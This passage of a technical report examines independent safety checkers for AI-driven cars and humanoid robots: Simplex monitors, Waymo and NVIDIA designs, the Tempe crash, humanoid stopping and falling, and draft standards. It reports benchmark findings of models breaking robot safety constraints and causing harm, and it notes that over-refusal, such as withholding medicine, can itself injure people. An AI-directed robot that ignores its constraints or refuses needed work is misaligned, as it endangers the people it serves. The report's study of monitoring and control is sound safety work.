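Waymo has documented the layer's existence and purpose, but only asserts that it is independent. The company doesn't say whether the layer has its own sensors, perception software or computer, how often it rejects a path, or what the car does after a rejection. The 2025 description suggests some overlap between the layer and the network that proposes the paths, because that network also produces the list of objects and "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on that list, it will miss the objects that the network misses.

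Because the layer uses AI, it is also less like the simple monitor in a Simplex design. A rule about braking distance may still be simple, but a learned judgement about whether a path is risky needs its own safety evidence.

By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven well over 100 million miles without a driver, and the company reported less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. This is substantial evidence about the whole car, but it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes. In *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, Jones (2025) interpreted the company's account as an effort to build trust after its cars had killed pets. That is no reason to disbelieve the account, but it was written for the public and is not a safety case.

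### Two stacks in a Mercedes-Benz

The Mercedes-Benz CLA runs two "stacks" (complete sets of driving software), one learned and one conventional, both supplied by NVIDIA. NVIDIA says a single learned system does the main driving, while a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and limits. The CLA has level 2 automation, meaning that the driver must supervise at all times. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares describes the same pairing in a luxury model intended for future robotaxis, which would have no driver to fall back on.

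This design is more clearly independent than Waymo's in one respect. NVIDIA describes the conventional side as a "safety-certified perception and planning stack", so it apparently does its own object detection and path planning. It could therefore detect a pedestrian the learned stack had missed and plan an alternative path, rather than only rejecting the learned stack's plan.

It is less clear which stack's path the car follows when the two disagree. According to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), Nvidia's Sarah Tariq said the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the learned stack's. The conventional stack is a safety monitor if it can veto a dangerous path, but if another program chooses between the stacks by weighing safety against comfort, safety depends on that program. Constellation Research's *A look at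 how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components. This may be the program that chooses, but its rules are not clear from the name.

The two stacks, though designed separately, can also fail together if a shared chip stops or glare blinds the cameras. NVIDIA says in its safety report that its platform offers diverse and redundant computers, sensors and software, but RoboHorizon reports that everything in the CLA demonstration ran on one chip, with cameras and radar but no lidar.

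### Tesla and the case for a single network

The argument for a more unified system is that conventional stacks cope poorly with situations their designers did not foresee. GM's *Compound AI* rates modular systems highly for safety assurance, because engineers can test each part separately, but finds that these systems generalise less well. A network that learns to drive directly from sensor data can use details that a list of objects leaves out, such as a pedestrian's posture.

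Compendium's *Autonomous Driving*, an anonymous reference page, places Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in this "end-to-end" group. That classification is weak evidence about the software's safety design, since Tesla could still surround such a network with conventional limits. In the version marketed as "FSD Supervised", the driver is the main independent check. Tesla's customers therefore have much the same monitoring task as Uber's operator, usually without her three weeks of training.

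Waymo argues that this approach is too risky for a car without a driver. Its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". Waymo competes with companies that use such systems, so its view isn't neutral, but the Tempe crash supports the underlying point. When the same chain of software both makes a plan and checks it, an error early in the chain can go unnoticed.

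### A checker with its own view of the road

A checker can rule out only the dangers it has information about. Suppose it receives the AI module's list of objects and confirms that the planned path stays at least two metres from each. If the module has missed a pedestrian, she is not on the list, and a path straight through her passes the test. Stricter rules would not help, so the checker needs another way to detect objects.

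*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the safety layer its own obstacle detector. The detector groups lidar points by their geometry and reports that a solid object is present, without trying to recognise it as a pedestrian or bicycle. This is much easier than classification, and the method is simple enough to analyse mathematically. If the learned system misses an obstacle that matters, the safety layer stops the car.

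The analysis guarantees detection of an obstacle at distance *x* if its height *y* satisfies

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the detection method. With illustrative values of 0.02 for *k* and 0.1 metres for *b*, the detector is certain to find an object one metre high from 45 metres away, but a half-metre object only from 20 metres. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within 45 metres from 52 mph and within 20 metres from 35 mph, before allowing for any delay. The guarantee therefore comes with a speed limit, which depends on the smallest obstacle that the car must avoid.

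Perception Simplex would not have needed the labels that caused problems for Uber's software, but its guarantee holds only if obstacles stand still or move away from the car, so it would not have covered the crash. The woman was in the neighbouring lane until about 1.5 seconds before the impact. By then the car was 28 metres away and needed at least 21 metres to stop with its brakes fully applied. A checker that waited until she entered the car's lane would have had about a third of a second to detect her and apply the brakes.

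### Synergistic Simplex: letting the two layers share information

Perception Simplex tends to stop for obstacles that pose no danger, because it has no information about lanes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tries to make it less cautious by letting the layers exchange information.

When the safety layer rejects a plan, it first sends the learned layer the constraint the plan violated, such as the location of an obstacle. If the learned layer's new plan passes the check, the car follows it. Otherwise the safety layer brakes. The safety proof still holds because the safety layer checks the second plan as strictly as the first.

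Sending information the other way is riskier. The safety layer uses the learned system's estimate of the lanes to decide how to respond to an obstacle. It brakes for one in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away. Safety standards normally forbid a trusted layer from using unverified information. *Synergistic Simplex* allows it only if the information neither feeds into the component being checked nor depends on it. Lane detection qualifies because obstacle detection neither uses the lane estimate nor contributes to it.

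The price becomes clear if both lane detection and obstacle detection fail. Let *f*₁ be the chance that the lane fault causes an accident by itself, *f*₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does so when nothing guards against it, and *f*₃ the chance that the lane fault also misleads the safety layer. The chance of an accident is then:

- learned system alone: *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂
- Perception Simplex: *f*₁
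- Synergistic Simplex: *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the results are 92, 20 and 56 percent. Sharing lane information is much safer than having no checker, but it loses half of the checker's benefit in this case.

How often both fail together is therefore crucial, and the definition of independence does not determine this. Two functions count as independent if neither uses the other's output, even if both use the same camera images. In the experiments, one learned driving system produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same sensor data, so heavy rain or a fault early in that system could corrupt both. The proof's guarantee does not cover such double failures, but designers should worry about them most.

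The researchers tested the safety layer in a driving simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times:

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle near the car's lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | Collided every time | Finished 10 of 10 runs |
| Perception Simplex | Never collided, but always stopped | Finished 1 of 10 |
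| Synergistic Simplex with lane information | Never collided, but always stopped | Finished 7 of 10 |

None of the systems hit the obstacle near the lane. Completed runs took about 15 seconds with either safety layer and 10.5 seconds without one. The learned system in this simulator could not accept corrections, so the researchers tested corrections in another simulator, where the car planned a way past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

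These results show that lane information can prevent many unnecessary stops. They don't show how the system would perform in ordinary traffic, because the obstacles stood still, the weather was clear, the sensors worked perfectly and there were no other vehicles. The rule for neighbouring lanes would have been a disadvantage in Tempe, because the car would only have released the accelerator until the woman stepped into its path. The simulated lidar also took only two readings a second, so waiting for the next reading could have used up the remaining third of a second.

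### Commands that are safe now but make the trip impossible

A checker that detects everything on the road perfectly can still approve a bad decision if the consequences come later. A car might pass the last exit before a closed road, or take a detour that leaves too little charge to reach its destination. No single movement is dangerous, so a collision monitor would not intervene.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, add a monitor for such decisions. They define a mission by the checkpoints the car must visit, its destination, the areas it must avoid and its remaining fuel. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor simulates several steps ahead. It accepts the command only if, at every simulated step, the car stays safe and can still complete the mission. Otherwise a fallback controller slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

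They tested the monitor in a simple highway simulator, deliberately introducing faulty commands that skipped checkpoints, entered forbidden areas or wasted fuel. Each system completed 108 runs:

| System | Missions completed | Runs entering a forbidden area |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 31% |
| Simplex monitor for collisions and similar dangers | 44% | 31% |
| Monitor of the mission's present state | 44% | 29% |
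| Monitor that predicts safety and mission progress | 73% | 15% |

The third row shows why prediction matters, because its monitor detected many of the faults but usually too late to save the mission. Predicting only one step ahead was also inadequate, with 52 percent of missions completed, while predicting four steps ahead worked almost as well as predicting eight. The planner in these runs followed fixed rules. In a smaller test in which a neural network gave the commands, the predictive monitor raised the success rate from 28 to 75 percent.

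The fallback controller was the main weakness. Rejecting a bad command helps only if the fallback can do better. In all 30 of the failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback had taken over but could not complete the mission, often because traffic was dense. In 24 of these runs, the car also broke a basic safety limit.

In runs without faults, the monitor also rejected between 1 and 11 percent of good commands, depending on how far ahead it checked. The rate did not rise or fall steadily with that distance, perhaps because there were few of these runs.

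### What remote staff can and cannot do

Remote staff are better suited to problems with the route than to sudden hazards. Waymo says its remote staff answer questions that a car sends when it needs help, for example with a blocked lane, and can suggest a path. According to the company, they do not steer or brake the car, and its software determines whether to follow their advice.

Arizona's rules at the time allowed the person responsible for intervening to be outside the vehicle, but a remote person could not have prevented the Tempe crash in the last second. At 43 mph, a car travels 29 metres during a 1.5-second reaction, and any delay in the video link would add to that distance. Uber's car was only 22 metres away when its software detected the emergency.

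This kind of help also depends on the car sending a request, which it won't do if its software is wrong but registers no uncertainty. Uber's software kept changing its classification of the woman, which a designer could treat as a sign of uncertainty, but it was not programmed to request help or slow down when this happened.

Remote staff can also get more requests than they can answer. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. A power cut affects every car in the area at once, so a company cannot plan its staffing around the average number of requests.

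### Weighing an independent checker against its costs

The main drawback of a checker is false braking. Suppose it tests the car's path ten times a second and wrongly rejects one safe path in a million. It makes 36,000 tests an hour, so it will brake needlessly about once every 28 hours. If the checker is needed in a real emergency once in 1,000 hours, there will be about 36 false stops for each useful one. Some false stops will cause crashes because the driver behind doesn't react in time. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber recorded with its software driving before the Tempe crash, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not attribute these to false braking, but they illustrate the risk of being hit from behind.

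Uber's one-second suppression was a poor way to deal with false alarms, because it also delayed the response to real hazards. Volvo's system brakes hard only when a collision is close, which leaves less time for a false alarm to develop. Lower speeds also help, because a car that needs less distance to stop gives the checker longer to wait for clear evidence. Braking at 0.92 g, a car stops in about 22 metres from 45 mph but only 7 metres from 25 mph. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but at that time it was testing only at speeds up to 25 mph.

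A second driving stack will also sometimes disagree with the first. If the car always follows the more cautious stack, it acts on the false alarms of both. If it usually follows the learned stack, it may override the conventional one when the conventional one is right. Designers at least need to decide in advance which system takes priority, which nobody had done for the Volvo's brake module.

A separate safety checker is less useful if it shares sensors with the system it checks. Volvo's system had its own radar and camera, so it could have caught some faults in Uber's sensors as well as in its software. A separate program that uses the same cameras can catch only software faults. *Synergistic Simplex* assumes that no sensor fails, and Waymo argues for combining cameras, lidar and radar because each works in conditions where another doesn't. Using different sensors helps the checker only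 if it receives their signals before a single network merges them.

The Tempe crash is the clearest evidence that an independent checker is worth having despite these drawbacks. An ordinary braking system already installed in the car would probably have saved the woman's life or at least reduced the force of the impact. The case is strongest for a checker that has its own sensors, checks only whether something solid is in the way, and intervenes late and firmly. The case weakens as the checker makes more complicated judgements, because its rules become harder to verify and false alarms harder to avoid.

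Braking is also a limited remedy, because the car may stop somewhere dangerous, such as on a level crossing or in a fast lane just beyond a bend. From March 2018, Arizona required companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare that the cars could reach a "minimal risk condition", a reasonably safe state such as a complete stop, but Arizona had no process for verifying this. Stopping on the hard shoulder is often safer than stopping in the lane, but to get there the car must find a gap in the traffic and steer through it. If the checker has just rejected the learned system's plan, another system has to plan this manoeuvre. A complete second stack like Nvidia's could in principle do so, but a checker that controls only the brakes cannot.

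## Humanoid robots: when the low-level controller is also learned

Unlike a stopped car, a humanoid robot has to keep balancing when it stands still, so it still depends on its low-level controller. Engineers have usually written that controller as a formula or a conventional program that they could analyse. On some recent humanoids it is a neural network, which leaves fewer trusted parts for a safety case to rely on.

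### Three learned layers in Helix 02

In January 2026 the American company Figure introduced Helix 02, the software that runs its humanoid robot. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers:

| Layer | Speed | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Slow | Interprets the scene and people's instructions, and sets goals such as carrying bowls to the counter |
| System 1 | 200 Hz | Turns camera images, touch and joint readings into targets for every joint |
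| System 0 | 1,000 Hz | Handles balance, contact and coordination, and sends commands to each joint's actuator |

System 0 completes five cycles for each set of targets it receives. It is a network with 10 million parameters that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments with varied conditions, to reproduce over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement.

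Figure made the change because walking and handling objects affect each other. Lifting something shifts the robot's balance, and taking a step changes what it can reach. Older robots often switched between one controller for walking and another for the arms, stopping to steady themselves before grasping an object and walking on. Figure calls this switching slow and brittle. In its main demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen for four minutes without help, performing 61 actions and closing a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. The demonstration is impressive, but a single four-minute run provides almost no information about how often the robot falls.

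### What moved across the boundary

On the Unitree G1, a neural network outputs target angles and a spring-and-damper formula converts them into torque. On Helix 02, one network outputs the targets and a second, System 0, converts them into actuator commands. Learning therefore extends at least one layer further down. How far is unclear, because Figure doesn't specify whether System 0's commands are torques or targets for another formula in the motors' electronics. If they are targets, Helix 02's lowest layer is closer to the G1's than it first appears.

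The safety case may lose less than the line count suggests, since nobody could prove 109,504 lines of code correct by reading them. But engineers can isolate a critical part of a conventional program, such as a torque cap or a kneeling routine, test it separately and show that the rest of the program can't alter it. They can't do the same with a network of 10 million parameters, because it doesn't divide into such parts.

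Retraining is a bigger problem. In a Simplex design, engineers can retrain the AI module without losing the evidence for the layers below it, but retraining System 0 changes one of those layers. If the robot is supposed to stand still until someone arrives when System 1 fails, System 0 has to keep it upright, so a fault in the new version could defeat both normal operation and the fallback.

A learned controller might still be safer in practice. It has been trained on more slips and stumbles in simulation than engineers could write rules for, and it may well fall less often than the code it replaced. Engineers can test that by pushing real robots, but the fall rate they measure applies to only one version of the network. Jäger and colleagues' tests of the delivery robot also showed that a controller can stay within its limits in a realistic simulation and exceed them on real ground.

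### Protections that may remain in the motors

Drivers and motors still sit beneath System 0. The firmware in the motors' own electronics may give Figure's robot limits like those of industrial motor drives. Such limits would apply whatever the networks above them commanded, and could cap the current, stop a joint before the end of its travel or shut down an overheating motor.

Figure's announcement doesn't describe any limits of this kind. It also doesn't specify whether the robot has an emergency stop independent of the three networks, what happens if System 0 crashes, what would stop the robot if System 0 were wrong, how the robot behaves when a person comes close, or whether any outside body has certified it. A product announcement wouldn't necessarily include such details, so their absence is not evidence that the protections are missing. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the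 safety of its humanoid robot Digit* mentions that Figure, too, was working on standards for humanoids that share space with people.

Limits on single joints protect people less on a humanoid than on a robot arm, because balance depends on all the joints together. If the firmware caps a knee's torque at 100 newton-metres and the robot needs 130 to catch itself after tripping, the robot falls even though the cap works as designed. Engineers therefore have to set the cap high enough for the robot to recover from a stumble, but a joint that strong can hurt someone.

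### Semantic, physical and operational safeguards

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which handles conversation with people and plans tasks lasting several minutes. It passes each step to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into movement. Together, the two models can control an entire humanoid. Under their control, Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, walked to a table, picked up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf.

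The learned part therefore extends far down the control stack here as well, but Google DeepMind has described its approach to safety in more detail than Figure has. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a page about the earlier version 1.5, divides safeguards into semantic, physical and operational. Semantic safeguards concern what an action means in its setting. In one example, the model watches a video of a child near an electrical outlet, identifies the risk of a shock and puts the last moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds. Physical safeguards include traditional measures against collisions and excessive force, and operational safeguards govern how people use the robot.

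Google DeepMind compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but a hazard must pass through every slice to cause an accident. The comparison holds only if the holes are in different places, which again requires the layers to be independent.

Google DeepMind leaves much of the robot's physical safety to others. Its *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card*, written for an earlier model that runs on the robot, recommends connecting the model to "hardware-specific safety-critical low-level controllers" that prevent collisions and regulate force. The company also warns that it has not tested its models on every make of robot and that customers are responsible for using them safely. This is close to the classic design, in which an unverified AI module sits above a trusted controller, but the robot's manufacturer has to build that controller, which is the hard part on a humanoid.

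### Stopping when a person comes near

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. The model also outperformed its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models on benchmarks for following safety instructions and for detecting people. These rankings show progress, but to use the model as a safety function, an engineer would need to know how often it misses a person, in what lighting and at what distance.

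Automatic resumption also creates a risk that the robot will restart while someone is still in the danger area but hidden from the camera, for example crouching behind a crate. The same model that failed to detect the person also controls the restart.

The same release introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for reasoning models that direct a robot's other programs. It tests whether the model enforces safety constraints, monitors its surroundings, judges whether a task is physically possible and asks a person when it is unsure. One test is whether the model refuses unsafe "tool calls", which are requests to run another program, such as a grasping skill. A model that attempts an impossible lift, or guesses which of two bottles someone meant, can cause harm even if the robot stays within its movement limits.

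*ARC* (2026) cites an earlier, related Google DeepMind benchmark on which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each broke at least 30 percent of constraints when they had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. ER 2 is newer than these 2025 models and specialised for robots. *ARC* also argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but insufficient, because it checks a model's behaviour under test conditions and doesn't certify a whole robot or settle what that robot may do at a particular site. *ARC* proposes its own compliance scheme to fill this gap, but the gap is real, since a robot can still fall over when its model correctly orders it to stop.

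Google DeepMind's page on version 1.5 describes the feature that stops a robot for people as part of ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's model card for the newer model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical use, including in healthcare, transportation and other areas where a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or property damage. Taken literally, this covers almost any humanoid working close to people, unless some other layer protects those people.

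The caution is justified because ER 2 both plans the task and watches for people, so a single misreading of the scene could produce a bad plan and a failure to stop, as happened in Uber's software. The model may also be too slow. Hansen and Xu report that when it identifies the moment an event happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, its average error is 0.96 seconds. The test didn't involve people approaching a robot, but a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that time, which may be the entire distance between the person and the robot.

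*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey by the group Grid Robotics, therefore assigns fast reactions to a separate monitor in its reference design. The survey covers robots run by general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which matched or beat specially trained networks on many robot benchmarks within weeks of its release. The monitor watches the user, the robot and its surroundings at a high rate. It can interrupt the reasoning model, or order the lowest layer to slow down or stop without waiting for the model to decide. It may use fixed rules, a small vision-language model or both. If the lowest layer is a network like System 0, though, the order still has to pass through a learned component.

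### Why cutting the power makes a robot fall

When a controller can't be trusted, the usual response is to bypass it and cut the power, but this makes a humanoid fall. A stiff pole with its weight concentrated 0.9 metres above the ground, leaning by 3 degrees, takes about 0.9 seconds to tip to 30 degrees, and a robot whose knees go limp drops faster. The robot can land on anyone within a distance roughly equal to its height. Limiting motor force doesn't help, because the force of the impact comes from the robot's weight.

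For *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Siemens engineers built a work cell, 3 metres by 1.5 metres, in which a Unitree G1 moved cubes along a conveyor. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone reaching or stepping through, guarded the open side. When someone broke the beams or pressed the emergency stop, an industrial safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stop and stand. The robot could not move again until an operator reset the system.

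Established methods cover the stop command until it leaves the safety controller, but the steps after that have no certified equivalent. In an ordinary Siemens emergency-stop circuit, the last step is a pair of heavy-duty switches that cut the power, with an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. On the humanoid, an ordinary computer and the manufacturer's balancing software replace those switches, and nobody has established a failure rate for either.

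The balancing software also takes up most of the stopping time:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller decides | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms |
| Robot's computer processes it | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

The slowest values add up to about 1.1 seconds. If the wireless link failed, the robot might wait up to 192 milliseconds before its timeout triggered a stop, which would bring the total to nearly 1.3 seconds.

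This time determines how far away people have to be. The standard ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between a light curtain and the hazard as

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*,

where *K* is the person's assumed speed, *T* is the total stopping time and *C* allows for how far a hand can reach through the beams before they detect it. For a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the first term is 1.6 × 1.1, or 1.76 metres. If the robot is walking toward the curtain at 0.5 metres per second, it adds another 0.55 metres, for a total of 2.3 metres before *C*. The cell itself was only 3 metres long. Because *T* depends mostly on uncertified balancing software, the distance is only as reliable as the slowest stop anyone has measured.

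### Why a walking robot can't freeze

How long a stop takes depends on where the robot is in its stride. With both feet on the ground it can slow down quickly. With one foot in the air, freezing would leave it toppling forward, so it has to finish the step first. A simple model treats the robot as a weight on a light leg. To stop, it must place a foot ahead of its centre of mass by

distance = speed × √(height of the centre of mass ÷ *g*),

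where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second, with the centre of mass 0.9 metres up, this comes to 1 × √(0.9 ÷ 9.8), or about 30 centimetres. A robot that has just received an order to stop because someone is in front of it may therefore have to step toward them.

An abrupt stop can also upset a humanoid's balance and cause the fall it was meant to prevent. While a faster brake is simply better on a saw, engineers working on a humanoid have to look for the fastest stop from which the robot can still recover.

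The Siemens engineers tested what happened when the robot lost contact with the safety controller while moving. They broke the connection in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point or disconnecting an antenna, and repeated each three times. The robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This shows that the fallback works, but 12 successes are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The engineers don't claim the complete system meets any safety rating.

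One possible improvement is a network that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before a safe stop becomes impossible. This resembles the recoverable region in Simplex, except that the region is estimated by a learned model rather than proved. The Siemens engineers think the network could reduce the risk, but it yields a probability rather than the kind of evidence that certification requires.

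### Standing still, kneeling and putting down a load

Holding a standing position is the quickest alternative to cutting the power, and it keeps the robot's hands where they were. It is safe only while the sensors, motors, battery and balancing software all keep working, and a fault in the balancing software may have caused the emergency.

Kneeling or sitting takes longer but ends in a better state, because a robot resting on a wide, low base may be able to switch off its motors without toppling. It would then have moved from an active safe state to one that needs neither power nor software. To get there, the robot still has to make a controlled movement of its whole body, and it needs room for its knees to come down.

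A load complicates both. Suppose a 65-kilogram robot holds a 23-kilogram box 40 centimetres in front of its centre of mass. The combined centre of mass is about 10 centimetres further forward than the robot's own, so the robot has to lean back. If it drops the box, it must correct that lean at once, and the box may land on someone's foot. Putting the box down first avoids both problems but keeps the arms moving after the order to stop. The best response depends on whether the danger is a person in the robot's path, who needs it to stop immediately, or a failing battery, which leaves time to put the box down.

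According to heise online, Agility Robotics gave an earlier version of its Digit robot a category 1 emergency stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped without falling. The company also added a data link for safety-critical signals such as emergency stops. Those robots still had to work behind barriers.

In September 2026, Agility unveiled the Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and stops or sits when necessary to avoid a collision. It also warns bystanders with lights and sounds before it moves. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) describes it dropping to its knees as a person comes around a corner.

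In an interview in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility said that such a robot must first recognise that it is facing a human rather than a stone pillar, and then power off parts of itself. This is harder than the obstacle detector's job in Perception Simplex, which is only to report that something solid is in the way. A warehouse robot would be useless if it knelt for every pillar, and dangerous if it mistook a crouching worker for a stack of boxes.

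Digit has also had a learned whole-body controller, described in NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*. Agility says that a software-based safety control mechanism powers the Digit 5's response. If that mechanism detects the person but a learned controller makes the robot kneel, the protection still depends on the learned controller. If a separate, simple program makes the robot kneel, engineers could analyse that program on its own, much like a Simplex backup.

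Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours of operation by September. Even with no dangerous failures, that would show only that such failures happen less than once in about 22,000 hours, at 95 percent confidence. Those hours are also weak evidence of how well the robots stop for people, because the earlier robots worked behind walls. Claims Journal notes that legged robots remain less predictable and riskier near people than wheeled ones. In a warehouse with flat floors, the simplest safety measure may be to put the same arms on a wide wheeled base that can't tip over.

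### What the standards cover

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, appeared in a new edition in 2025. According to the Siemens engineers, the standard and a companion document, ISO/TS 15066, allow robots to share space with people in several ways. The robot can stop while a person is in its area. It can slow down as the person gets closer, a method called speed and separation monitoring. It can limit its power and force so that contact stays below thresholds drawn from studies of the human body. A person can also guide the robot by hand.

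*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) turns some of these measures into rules for a humanoid directed by a large language model. For example, the robot may move at no more than 30 percent of its maximum speed when a person is closer than 1 metre. These numbers are specific to the experiment and do not come from ISO 10218. Other rules stop the robot if a person comes even closer or the camera disconnects, and keep it inside its workspace.

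The language model receives the rules once, in its instructions, and a separate program monitors whether the robot complies. Both get their distances from the same camera, which is not safety-rated. Stopping the robot when the camera disconnects protects against a complete failure, but not against incorrect distance readings. If the camera showed a person at 2 metres who was really at 0.9, both the model and the monitor would rely on that reading.

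All these measures assume that a robot can stop without creating a new danger. They specify when a humanoid should stop, but not how it can stop without falling. According to the proposal for a new standard on the website of BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025, according to a listing by Serbia's national standards institute. By June 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had moved it to the next stage, a committee draft open for consultation, so its requirements could still change. The German standards body DIN began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a European standard.

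The draft standard ISO 25785-1 covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have legs or balance on wheels. The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so the same model of robot in someone's home would be out of scope. A second part will cover fitting these robots into a particular workplace.

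Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports on a government draft that sets a 2028 deadline for the standards, which would cover areas including safety, testing and ethics. Standards currently lag behind the market. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, cite a projection that manufacturers will ship about 82,000 humanoids in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024. Research has also focused less on standards and cybersecurity than on physical safety, which was the subject of most of the 121 studies reviewed in Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025).

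### The case for a separate certified layer

Some engineers want to give humanoids a safety layer with its own computer, sensors and certificates, regardless of which networks run above it. Nvidia is selling the parts for such a layer as Halos for Robotics. Dotson (2026) describes them in *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* as an industrial computer, a connection for sensors, an operating system with safety functions, and applications that can use cameras outside the robot. An inspection laboratory helps companies prepare for certification by outside bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions. Agility was the first company to use Halos.

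The outside cameras are probably the most useful addition. A camera on a warehouse wall can detect a person around a corner before the robot can, and it keeps working when the robot's own sensors fail. The certified computer addresses the Siemens engineers' finding that the G1's onboard computer was not safety-rated. But using certified parts doesn't certify the whole robot. Someone still has to show that the robot can carry out the stop that the safety layer commands, and the failure rate of that step is unknown when the balancing controller is learned. Some Halos applications also use AI agents to adjust the robot's behaviour, so the safety layer itself can include learned components.

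The argument for such a layer is strongest for harms that develop in a fraction of a second and that simple sensors can measure, such as an arm swinging toward someone's head. No reasoning model is fast or reliable enough to be the only protection against these harms.

### Gentle movements and the wrong medicine

Others argue that limits on speed, force and distance do not prevent many of the harms a household or hospital robot can cause. Suppose a care-home robot brings a resident a cup of tablets meant for the person next door. It slows down as it approaches, grips the cup lightly and stops at arm's length. The robot has obeyed every physical limit, and tightening those limits would not stop it from delivering the wrong medicine.

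*LEASH* (2026) calls such dangers semantic hazards and argues that robots directed by general-purpose models meet many more of them, because they plan and act in places nobody has mapped in advance. On its benchmark, RoboRisk, six models caused harm at rates from 9.06 to 76.92 percent. A benchmark built around risks exaggerates the danger of ordinary use, but the spread shows that the choice of model matters a great deal. Rachman and colleagues point out that even a small error rate adds up. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 percent of the time makes 100 mistakes a day.

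*LEASH* proposes a three-gate safety layer that can work with almost any model. The planner and all three gates share one safety policy, which makes the system consistent. But if the policy omits a hazard, such as two residents with the same surname, every gate can miss it.

Simple safeguards can protect against some semantic hazards. Rachman and colleagues imagine a resident asking for a "nice and toasty" bath. A valve that limits the water temperature would prevent scalding however the robot interpreted the request. When delivering medication, the robot could scan a barcode on the cup and another on the resident's wristband, and a conventional program could release the cup only if they matched. If the robot makes 200 deliveries a day and gets 99 percent right, it makes two errors a day. If the barcode check misses one error in 1,000, a wrong dose gets through about once in 500 days, provided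 the errors are independent. If a pharmacist labels the cup wrongly, neither the robot nor the check will catch the mistake.

Checks like these work for dangers that someone has thought of. The robot also needs to notice that a resident is choking on a tablet, or that the person asking for a second dose is confused, and only a learned component has much chance of doing so. The two approaches protect against different harms, and the disagreement is over which should have priority. It would be sensible to let the semantic layer refuse a task or request a lower speed, but never raise a force limit or cancel a stop. An error in the reasoning model could then make the robot less helpful without removing the physical protection.

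But refusing to act can also cause harm. A robot that withholds heart medicine because it can't confirm a name may injure the resident, just as delivering the wrong cup may. There is usually time to involve a person, unlike in a fall or a collision. A nurse can confirm a doubtful delivery in a minute or two, as long as the robot asks and someone is free to answer.

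## The Triton attack: when the safety controller itself is compromised

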